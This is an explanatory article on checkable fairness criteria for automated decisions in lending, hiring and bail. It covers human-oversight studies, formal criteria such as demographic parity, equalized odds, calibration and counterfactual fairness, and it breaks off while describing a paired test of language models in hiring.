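# Checkable fairness criteria for automated decisions that people cannot review one by one

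## What is an automated decision, and why can people not check each one?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computed score, ranking or classification makes or materially shapes. Employers screen job applicants this way, banks grant or refuse loans, judges consult risk scores before they release or detain someone awaiting trial, and public agencies sort claims for benefits. Such a decision can be wrong about one person or unfair to a group, as when a lender turns away good borrowers of one race more often than good borrowers of another. Concern about fairness predates this software. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of the field, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s.

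The words "materially shapes" matter because software often only makes a recommendation, and a person or another company acts on it. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the European Union's highest court, concerned such a case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The court noted that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases, and held that producing the score was itself the decision. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the agency would not have owed her an explanation, and the bank could not have explained the score because it had never seen the calculation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill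 26-189*, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, sets a lower bar, requiring only that the output affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it.

### From past records to a decision

Only some of these systems learn from data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three kinds of automation. An agency may translate its written eligibility rules into code. A school may train software to reproduce the marks human graders gave past essays. A lender may search its records for patterns that predict who will repay, and base its decisions on those predictions. Most research on fairness concerns prediction, so this section follows one case of it.

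The lender holds records that show past borrowers' income, credit history, and whether they repaid. A developer fits a model to these records by finding a formula that predicts, as accurately as possible, who repaid from the other facts. The model then gives a new applicant a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that someone with the same income and credit history would repay. The score is inferred from other people's behavior, and the CJEU describes SCHUFA's scoring as based on the assumption that a person will behave as others with comparable characteristics have behaved.

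Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what the errors cost. Suppose a default costs the lender D, and refusing a good borrower costs it R in lost profit. For an applicant who will repay with probability p, lending has an expected loss of (1 − p) × D and refusing has an expected loss of p × R. Lending is cheaper when p is greater than D / (D + R). If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the same threshold for a system meant only to make as few errors as possible. If a default costs nine times as much as refusing a good borrower, the threshold rises to 0.9. The same applicant, with a score of 0.8, would get the loan under the first threshold but not under the second.

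Hiring systems follow the same steps with less exact data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor that assessed 3.4 million applicants for jobs at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, as examples of people to recommend, and random profiles from its database, as examples of people not to recommend. The model gave every applicant a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it meant "do not recommend", although some clients preferred three or five grades. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended, and employers typically rejected those.

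The training data included nobody who had done the job badly. The random profiles presumably belonged mostly to people who had never tried it. The score measures how closely an applicant's play resembles that of the employees the client picked, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this resemblance predicts good work. Records often capture something other than what the decision-maker cares about. For example, courts that want to know who will commit a crime have data on who was arrested.

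### Groups, rates and the four possible results

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, and the law restricts unequal treatment based on that characteristic. United States law also covers religion, disability and place of birth, among others. A model can still infer the characteristic after it is deleted from the data. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such visit reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many similar signals, which together can predict it fairly well.

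Comparisons between groups start from two rates. The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property being predicted, such as repaying a loan. The selection rate is the share of the group that the system selects. At pymetrics, where selection meant a recommendation and so helped the applicant, the selection rate was 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants across all positions together. Neither rate shows whether the system selected the right people. For that, each decision has to be set against the truth, which gives four possible results. Statisticians call the table of these results a confusion matrix. Here is one for 1,000 invented loan applicants, 800 of whom would repay:

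| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| **System grants the loan** | True positive: 720 | False positive: 40 |
| **System refuses the loan** | False negative: 80 | True negative: 160 |

The base rate is 80%. The selection rate is 76%, since 760 of the 1,000 people get loans. The true positive rate is the share of people with the property who are selected, which is 720 of 800, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property who are selected, which is 40 of 200, or 20%. Precision is the share of selected people who have the property, which is 720 of 760, or about 95%. A higher threshold would lead to fewer bad loans but more refusals of good borrowers.

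A "positive" decision means only that the system selected the person. Selection can be a benefit or a burden, so whether a rate is good or bad for a group depends on what selection does to the people selected. Mitchell and colleagues use lending and pretrial risk assessment as running examples. In lending, the positive decision is to grant the loan, so a false positive is a person who receives money and does not pay it back. A high false positive rate for a group means that the lender gives loans to many members who will not repay, which is a mixed benefit to them because a default damages their credit record. In pretrial risk assessment, the positive decision is to detain, so a high false positive rate means that the court jails many members who would not have been arrested again.

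A real lender never has the bottom row of the invented table, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender can calculate precision from its own records, but it can only estimate the base rate and the true and false positive rates. A court has the same problem in reverse, because a person in detention has no opportunity to be arrested again.

### Two hundred hours per position

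The positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each, and Bommasani and colleagues judge it infeasible for people to review them all. At five minutes per application, reading the applications for one position would take a person about 200 hours, or five full working weeks.

Most vacancies attract far fewer applicants. The personnel-software company Workday put the median at 69 applicants per filled role in October 2026, according to a blog post from a résumé-checking service (Past the Bots, 2026, *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)*). At five minutes each, a person could review 69 applications in under six hours. The pymetrics figure of 2,404 is a mean, so it is not directly comparable with Workday's median, and it describes the top of the market, because most of the employers in that data have revenues of at least $5 billion a year. Applicant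 numbers are also rising lower down the market. Workday's median was 58 a year earlier, and LinkedIn's chief executive says that job seekers send out 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*).

Even for large employers, reviewing every application is "infeasible" partly because of the cost. The average employer in the pymetrics data received about 27,000 applications over four years. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 2,240 hours, or less than a third of one full-time job in each of those years. Large companies could pay for that, but they buy screening software largely to avoid the expense.

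Even if an organization paid for the hours of review, two difficulties would remain. First, a reviewer may be unable to judge what is in the file. A pymetrics application is a long list of measurements of how someone played a set of games, and a recruiter cannot independently tell from them that the score should have been higher. Second, reading files one at a time can hide a disparity between groups, even when each file is easy to understand. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 10 in every 100 good borrowers from one group and 20 in every 100 from another. Each refusal looks like an ordinary mistake, and both groups have many of them. The disparity appears only when the refusals are counted by group, so a reviewer can correct many errors without noticing it.

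### What people can do instead

There are three jobs that a person might do around such a system, and discussions of "human oversight" often run them together.

A person can decide each case and treat the score as advice, as happens where there are few cases. Earlier research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that when employers had fewer applications to handle, they shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of the ranking between 18% and 31% of the time. A person who decides each case can consider facts that the software has no field for. But two applicants with identical files may get different reviewers, which brings back the inconsistency that formal rules are meant to reduce.

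A person can review only the cases that someone contests. The European Union's data protection law grants a right to human intervention and to contest the decision in many fully automated cases. Colorado's law lets a person who has suffered an adverse outcome ask for human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the result, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The workload shrinks a great deal. Of 2,404 applications about 1,005 would end in rejection, and if one rejected applicant in twenty objected, a recruiter could give each of those 50 files half an hour and finish in 25 hours. (The one in twenty is a guess. People object only if they know that a system rejected them and believe that objecting is worth the trouble.)

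*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes software that determined eligibility for a state-provided caregiver and included a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded none for one applicant because the applicant was an amputee. The entry was accurate but defeated the purpose of the form. Someone with the power to change the result could have corrected it quickly, which is what this kind of review is for.

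A person can instead audit the system as a whole, which means checking its decisions, data or code against a stated criterion. The auditor compares rates across groups, and a computer can calculate a selection rate for four million applications about as easily as for four thousand. An audit can find the lender's gap between 10 and 20 wrongful refusals per hundred if someone has recorded the groups and the outcomes. It would very likely miss the amputee, because that case is one correct entry in a large table.

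### Two ways to tell a system what is fair

An auditor checking whether a system is fair needs a standard, and so does a developer trying to build a fair one. There are two broad ways to provide this standard.

One is to train a system on human moral judgement. Researchers show people many cases, ask which decisions are fair, and fit a model to the answers so that it can judge cases that nobody has judged. The essay grader, by contrast, was trained on past decisions. Records of past decisions, such as a bank's old loan files, show what people did rather than what they should have done. Researchers can test a model of moral judgement by comparing its verdicts with those of people whose answers it was not trained on.

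The other is to specify a fairness criterion, which is a condition on the system's decisions stated precisely enough that data or proof can show whether it holds. For example, a criterion might require that, among applicants who would repay, the lender grants loans to women and men at the same rate. People may dispute whether this is the right criterion, but two auditors with the same complete records should get the same numbers when they check it.

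Both approaches use people's moral views, either as a set of examples or as a written condition, and some work combines the two. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) shows participants predictions of criminal risk that could determine whether a defendant is jailed or freed on bail. Participants compare the attributes of two defendants and judge which one should get the better decision. The aim is to turn these answers into a mathematical definition of fairness for that setting.

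## Does human review catch unfair decisions?

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search more than 180,000 CVs with each person's name, photo and gender hidden. They still contact women about jobs less often than men, relative to the number of each in the database. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found this gap by pooling all the contacts in each month and comparing the rates. The gap would not have been visible in any single CV, and a recruiter reviewing one decision would probably have found good reasons for that decision.

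Even a reviewer who reads dozens of files can miss such a gap. The lender in the earlier example wrongly refused 10% of good borrowers in one group and 20% in the other. Suppose a reviewer there read the files of 20 good borrowers from each group and recognized every wrongful refusal. About a quarter of the time, the reviewer would find no more wrongful refusals in the worse-treated group than in the other. Reviewers might still narrow a gap they have not noticed, if they happen to correct more of the errors that hurt the worse-treated group. Researchers have tested whether this happens, mostly in hiring, lending and criminal justice.

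### Following biased advice

In an early experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict the risk posed by criminal defendants, with or without a computed risk score. Workers who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate it was. The score also raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

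Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied hiring decisions in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Their 528 participants were also online workers, not recruited for their experience in hiring. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Separate raters had scored the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set how strongly its recommendations favored one race.

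Without advice, participants choosing for high-status jobs picked a white majority 49% of the time. That figure rose to 90% when the system recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the system was moderately biased, participants favored white candidates at almost the same rate as it did. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices toward them.

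The experiment's design made the advice easy to follow. The qualified candidates were so similar that the recommendation was the main difference between them, and anyone who accepted both of a severely biased system's picks automatically selected a majority from one race. Participants also saw each kind of advice only once, and a single list recommending two white candidates is weak evidence of bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence about close calls but weaker evidence about how reviewers handle obviously wrong recommendations.

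Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that researchers had documented it in aviation long before current AI. Its causes include the reviewer's motivation, the organization they work in, and the design of the software. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of this bias. However, an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

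### Professionals who knew that the system could discriminate

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier either done timed addition or played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen had done well.

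About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favoring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as much as the fair one, but didn't follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the model's advice fully. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a system's advice "algorithm aversion".

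That reluctance did not keep the model's bias out of the decisions. Professionals deciding alone favored women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. Their own stated preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions, so the model's bias seems to have come on top of theirs. (No group used the generic model without the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning had some effect.)

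### Recruiters and admissions officers at work

The evidence from Jobindex is more favorable to reviewers. Since 2023, a system there has recommended 100 candidates to recruiters for each job, which they can use or skip before searching for themselves. Kaya and Bogers analyzed 58,765 jobs over 27 months and compared women's and men's chances of being contacted, which helps the candidate. The table gives their results as impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, here men.

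| Who chose the candidates | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| System alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top picks | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters choosing from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, searching afterwards | 0.88 |
| Both of these steps together | 0.85 |

The combination of recruiter and system came closest to equal rates, but recruiters chose when to use the system, often based on a job's industry or how hard it looked. The jobs where they used it may therefore differ from the jobs where they didn't. The system's own top picks were slightly more even on the jobs where recruiters used its list (0.71) than across all jobs (0.70), which is weak evidence of such a difference. It is safer to compare only within the jobs where recruiters used the list, where the ratio rose from 0.71 for the system's top picks to 0.79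 for the candidates recruiters chose.

Kaya and Bogers cannot explain how recruiters who did not see gender narrowed a gender gap. They suspect that closer attention helped, because the ratio was higher for the CVs recruiters opened than for those they only saw, and higher still for the people they contacted. The ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online, qualified or not. If Jobindex handled more vacancies in male-dominated trades, the ratio could fall below 1 even if no recruiter passed over a qualified woman.

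In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models of similar accuracy for a selective US university. Each model scored applicants' chances of admission from 1 to 10, and the two disagreed on 73% of the 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw only one of the two scores, picked at random. If the officers relied on the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when the officers saw the higher one. Their admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21).

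The experiment rules out a large average effect of swapping one score for the other, at least in this setting, but not a smaller one that would matter to applicants. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants in question got in, so an effect of that size would raise their chances by roughly a quarter. The design also can't distinguish officers who ignored the score from officers who used it but discounted small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and officers might respond differently to an explicit recommendation to reject.

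The null result is also not evidence that the officers caught unfair scores. Both models learned from the university's past admissions decisions, and a bias in those decisions could lower both of an applicant's scores. Showing one score instead of the other would not expose that bias.

### Telling unfair outputs apart and acting on them

People in these studies followed the system closely, loosely or hardly at all. Whether each pattern is good or bad depends on which outputs they changed. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2025), Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker analyze this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory describes a reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells unfair outputs from fair ones, and response bias measures how readily they intervene.

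Let H be the share of unfair outputs that a reviewer changes, and F the share of fair outputs that the same reviewer changes. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. Then:

- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), where a higher value means more reluctance to intervene.

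Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are unfair. One reviewer changes 69% of the unfair outputs and 31% of the fair ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a response bias of 0. This reviewer corrects about 35 unfair outputs but also alters about 290 fair ones. A more reluctant colleague changes 31% of the unfair outputs and 7% of the fair ones, which gives the same sensitivity but a response bias of 1. The colleague makes about 15 corrections and 65 mistaken changes. A manager who tells the colleague to intervene more often can get the extra 20 corrections, but also gets more than 200 extra mistakes. To make the extra corrections without the extra mistakes, the colleague would need to become better at telling unfair outputs from fair ones, for instance with more time or better information.

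In this account, automation bias is largely a problem of reluctance, although a reviewer who stops checking will lose sensitivity too. The European professionals, by contrast, departed from the advice constantly, but no more from the discriminatory model than from the fair one, which suggests little sensitivity to the difference. Lee and colleagues cite two other studies with opposite findings. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, which is worse than stepping in at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

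Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which outputs were unfair. This is feasible when an applicant's income was entered wrongly, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult or impossible to identify the unbiased outcome. When the unfairness is a gap between groups, there may be no single unfair output, so a reviewer would need to judge a whole batch of decisions with the groups marked. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

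### Green's objection, and the facts a model lacks

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that such rules can do harm. The policies typically let an agency use an algorithm if a person oversees it, but Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. An agency can still meet the requirement by appointing someone, and then adopt a system whose faults nobody has fixed. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the problem. Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify its use and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

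The main reply is that reviewers have information that the model lacks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes a tool that predicts from recorded facts such as age and criminal history, and a judge who has those facts but may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo. In lending, HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, gives the examples of a change in income due to parental benefits and of property that could serve as collateral. But irrelevant influences in the courtroom, such as a defendant's demeanor or the judge's own fatigue, can make the judge's prediction worse.

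Field studies have found that human discretion can reduce racial disparities or add to them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers use a risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate, and being selected for investigation burdens the family. Cheng and colleagues (2022), as summarized by Lee and colleagues, found that the gap in selection rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone but was 9% after the workers' decisions. In Kentucky, where a risk score set a recommended default for bail, Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation in favor of harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

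In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

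This supports the reply to Green, but it only modestly supports the policies he criticizes, since they require a reviewer without requiring a check that the reviewer is one of the 10%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk tools, and that there is little evidence on when this improves decisions. A court that wanted to leave overrides to the judges who are good at them would have trouble identifying those judges from their reasons, because a bad override can come with a plausible explanation. It would have to track how each judge's overrides turned out over many cases.

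## Which fairness criteria are precise enough to check?

Tracking how decisions turn out only helps if someone has settled which numbers should match. Researchers have proposed many such criteria and written them as formulas, so vagueness rarely stops an auditor. The usual difficulty is getting the information the formulas need. Auditors can check some criteria with just a list of decisions, but others depend on facts that nobody records or on judgments that people dispute.

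An invented lender shows the differences. It has 1,000 applicants in two groups of equal size, and for once somebody knows who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 250 | 150 |
| Would repay, and the lender approved them | 200 | 120 |
| Would default, and the lender approved them | 50 | 70 |
| All approvals | 250 | 190 |

### Equal shares of loans

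Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

Here P(approved | A) is the share of Group A that the lender approves. The lender approves 50% of Group A and 38% of Group B, so it fails this criterion. Its impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, slightly below the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact in the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employers. The criterion addresses exclusion, whatever its cause. An auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's group, and can run the check before any loan comes due.

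*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can meet the criterion by choosing carefully in Group A and carelessly in Group B, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on Group B. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction wherever base rates differ. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.6, lower than the 0.76 of the lender in the table. To reach parity without cutting loans to Group A, the lender in the table would have to approve 60 more people in Group B. Only 30 of the people it refused there would repay, so at least 30 of the new loans would go bad.

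Both objections assume that the recorded outcome is the right standard for judging decisions. This assumption is easier to accept for loan repayment than for hiring, where the records may show only who resembles the current staff. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

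The lender might answer that Group B has lower incomes. Conditional demographic parity allows for this by comparing only people who are alike on some factor that counts as a legitimate reason for the decision:

P(approved | A, income band) = P(approved | B, income band), for every band

Suppose 250 applicants in Group A but only 100 in Group B have high incomes, and in each group the lender approves 70% of the high-income applicants and 30% of the rest. The lender then approves 175 + 75 = 250 applicants in Group A and 70 + 120 = 190 in Group B, as in the table. It fails demographic parity but passes the conditional version.

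The result now depends on whether income is a legitimate factor, which the formula cannot determine. If employers underpay Group B, the lender is passing on their discrimination. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision-maker can game the check through the choice of factor. For instance, a lender in a segregated city could make almost any gap disappear by comparing only people from the same street. According to *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), legal or domain experts should choose the factors, but the researchers had no such experts available and chose arbitrarily for their own tests. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) assumes that both groups have members at every value of the factor, which is true less often when the factor is divided into finer bands.

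### Comparing decisions with outcomes

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only the people who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

The lender approves 200 of 250 good borrowers in Group A and 120 of 150 in Group B. That is 80% in both, so it passes. The harm in view is a gap in wrongful refusals, like the earlier lender's 10% and 20%. Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds a matching condition for people who would default:

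P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

The lender approves 50 of 250 such people in Group A and 70 of 350 in Group B. Both rates are 20%, so the lender passes again. The added condition matters most where being selected is a burden, as in pretrial detention.

Perfect prediction always satisfies both criteria. But checking either one requires the true outcome for everyone it covers, including people among the 560 whom the lender refused, and a real lender can only estimate the outcomes of people it refused.

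Hardt and colleagues calculated what the criteria would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and four racial categories. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the applicant has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white applicants. To match both rates, the lender had to give up its better accuracy for white applicants, partly by deciding at random within a range of scores. The researchers consider it a merit that this cost falls on the lender, who can invest in better prediction, rather than on the applicants, who can't. Partly to bring out the contrast between the criteria, they counted a default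 on any account a person held, which is far more common than a default on a new loan, so the figures are better evidence for the order of the costs than for their size.

Error rates can also differ when every prediction is as good as anyone could make it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) give a weather example in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. On each of ten winter days, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were excellent, and nobody could have picked out the first city's two dry days in advance. But if people in both cities take any forecast above 50% to mean "rain", the false positive rate is 100% in the first city and 0% in the second.

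Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude from this kind of case that error rates are a poor way to detect discrimination, and that forcing the rates to match often means treating some low-risk people as high-risk. Their argument is strong against treating a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but weaker against investigating the gap, which sometimes arises because the lender knows too little about one group, as the credit scores suggest.

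### What an approval or a score means

Equal precision starts from the people the lender approved and compares how many of them would repay:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

The lender fails, with 200 of 250 (80%) in Group A and 120 of 190 (63%) in Group B. Chouldechova calls this criterion predictive parity. It is meant to catch decisions that are less reliable for one group than for another, which is serious when the decision is to detain someone. It is the easiest outcome-based criterion for a lender to check because it involves only people who got loans.

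The lender could have produced this gap without holding Group A to a higher standard. Suppose the decisions come from a score with a threshold of 0.5. In Group A, all 250 approved applicants scored 0.8, and 200 of them would repay. In Group B, 30 approved applicants scored 0.8, and 24 of them would repay. The other 160 scored 0.6, and 96 of them would repay. Everyone faced the same threshold, and a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of repayment in both groups. Precision differs only because most approved applicants in Group B were closer to the threshold.

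The score in this example meets the criterion of calibration, at least for the approved applicants. Calibration requires that a given score mean the same probability in every group:

P(would repay | score s, A) = P(would repay | score s, B), for every score s

Real scores take many values, so an auditor sorts people into bins by score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) uses a stricter version of calibration, which requires the scores of a group's members in each bin to add up to the number of them who have the predicted property. The 160 people in Group B with a score of 0.6 pass, since 160 × 0.6 = 96, the number who have the property. Calibration protects people from a score that overstates their group's risk. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women are usually less likely than men with similar records to commit a violent crime later, so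 a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk.

A calibrated score can still be very unfair. The lender could give all 500 people in Group B a score of 0.3, which is their base rate. The score would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but the lender would refuse all 150 of the group's good borrowers. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighborhood. A bank that scored applicants only by neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history, could have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy minority applicants.

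Whether a system counts as fair can depend on the criterion used. Chouldechova shows that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, was close to calibrated for Black and white defendants and had equal precision for both groups at the usual thresholds, but its error rates were unequal. This combination follows mathematically when the groups' base rates of reoffending differ.

Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on their own criteria. They describe two scoring systems. One adds or subtracts points for a person's group, or for a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which happens to differ between the groups. They choose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both systems. Any check that uses only those three variables must therefore pass both systems or fail both, although many people would call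 only the first discriminatory. They recommend treating a failed check as a reason to look further, and warn that a pass does not prove fairness.

### Similar people, similar decisions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare individuals instead of groups. Their rule is that people who are similar for the purpose of the decision should get similar decisions. To make that precise, they assume a distance function d, which assigns any two applicants x and y a number from 0 (alike) to 1 (entirely different). The system gives each applicant a probability of approval, and for a yes-or-no decision the rule is:

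|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have a chance between 65% and 75%.

An ordinary threshold almost always breaks this rule. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.51 is certain to get the loan and one who scores 0.49 is certain not to, although the two are nearly identical. To comply, the lender would have to decide close cases partly at random, with the chance of approval rising gradually with the score.

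The rule is meant to prevent arbitrary differences in treatment that don't show up in group averages. The lender refused 30 good borrowers in Group B while approving 70 people there who would default, and selection rates don't show whether the refused and approved applicants had similar applications. But Dwork and colleagues prove that the rule guarantees nearly equal selection rates only if the two groups as a whole are close under d. If d takes account of income and Group B is poorer, the lender can treat similar people alike and still approve Group B applicants at a much lower rate.

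Dwork and colleagues want d to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organization could propose it. They admit that obtaining d is among the hardest parts of their approach. Some researchers try to learn it from human judgments. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), even an auditor who knows d cannot guarantee from a sample of applicants that the rule holds for every pair in the population. The paper offers a weaker guarantee instead.

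### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what the system would have decided about the same person if that person had belonged to a different group. For an applicant with recorded facts x who belongs to group a, and for any other group a′, their condition is:

P(approved, had the group been a | x, a) = P(approved, had the group been a′ | x, a)

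Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the calculation needs a causal model. This is a set of equations for how each recorded fact arises from a person's group, other facts and unmeasured background factors.

Suppose that the lender approves anyone with at least 24 months in their current job. In the causal model, a person's months equal 24 plus a personal reliability term, minus 6 for members of Group B, because some employers are quicker to fire them. An applicant from Group B has 20 months. The calculation runs as follows:

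1. Work backward from the 20 months, which gives a reliability term of 2.
2. Switch the group to A, which removes the 6-month penalty.
3. Work forward again, which gives 26 months.

The lender refuses the real applicant and would have approved the counterfactual one, so its rule is not counterfactually fair.

Even a perfect predictor can fail this criterion. If prejudiced employers cause members of Group B to lose jobs and then default, repayment depends on group membership, and a lender that predicts repayment perfectly will carry the effects of that prejudice into its decisions. Equalized odds would not detect this. Deleting group membership from the data does not solve the problem either. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of a certain race, who have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges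 extra for red cars and ignores race will overcharge drivers of that race. In a simple linear version, adding race to the formula lets the insurer fix the unfairness by subtracting the part of the color preference that is unrelated to driving.

The arithmetic is easy to check, but the causal model behind it is much harder to defend. An analyst who thought the missing six months had nothing to do with group membership would use different equations and might find the same lender fair. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes the general point that a system is counterfactually fair only relative to the true causal model, which the model an analyst fits can at best approximate.

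### The paired test

A paired test is a practical fairness check in which an auditor submits two cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions. The auditor needs a way to submit invented cases, but doesn't need true outcomes, a distance function or a causal model.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, with a method used to study human employers. In the classic study, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The model answered "yes" or "no" when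 asked whether a candidate should get a phone interview, on a setting meant to make it give the same answer every time.

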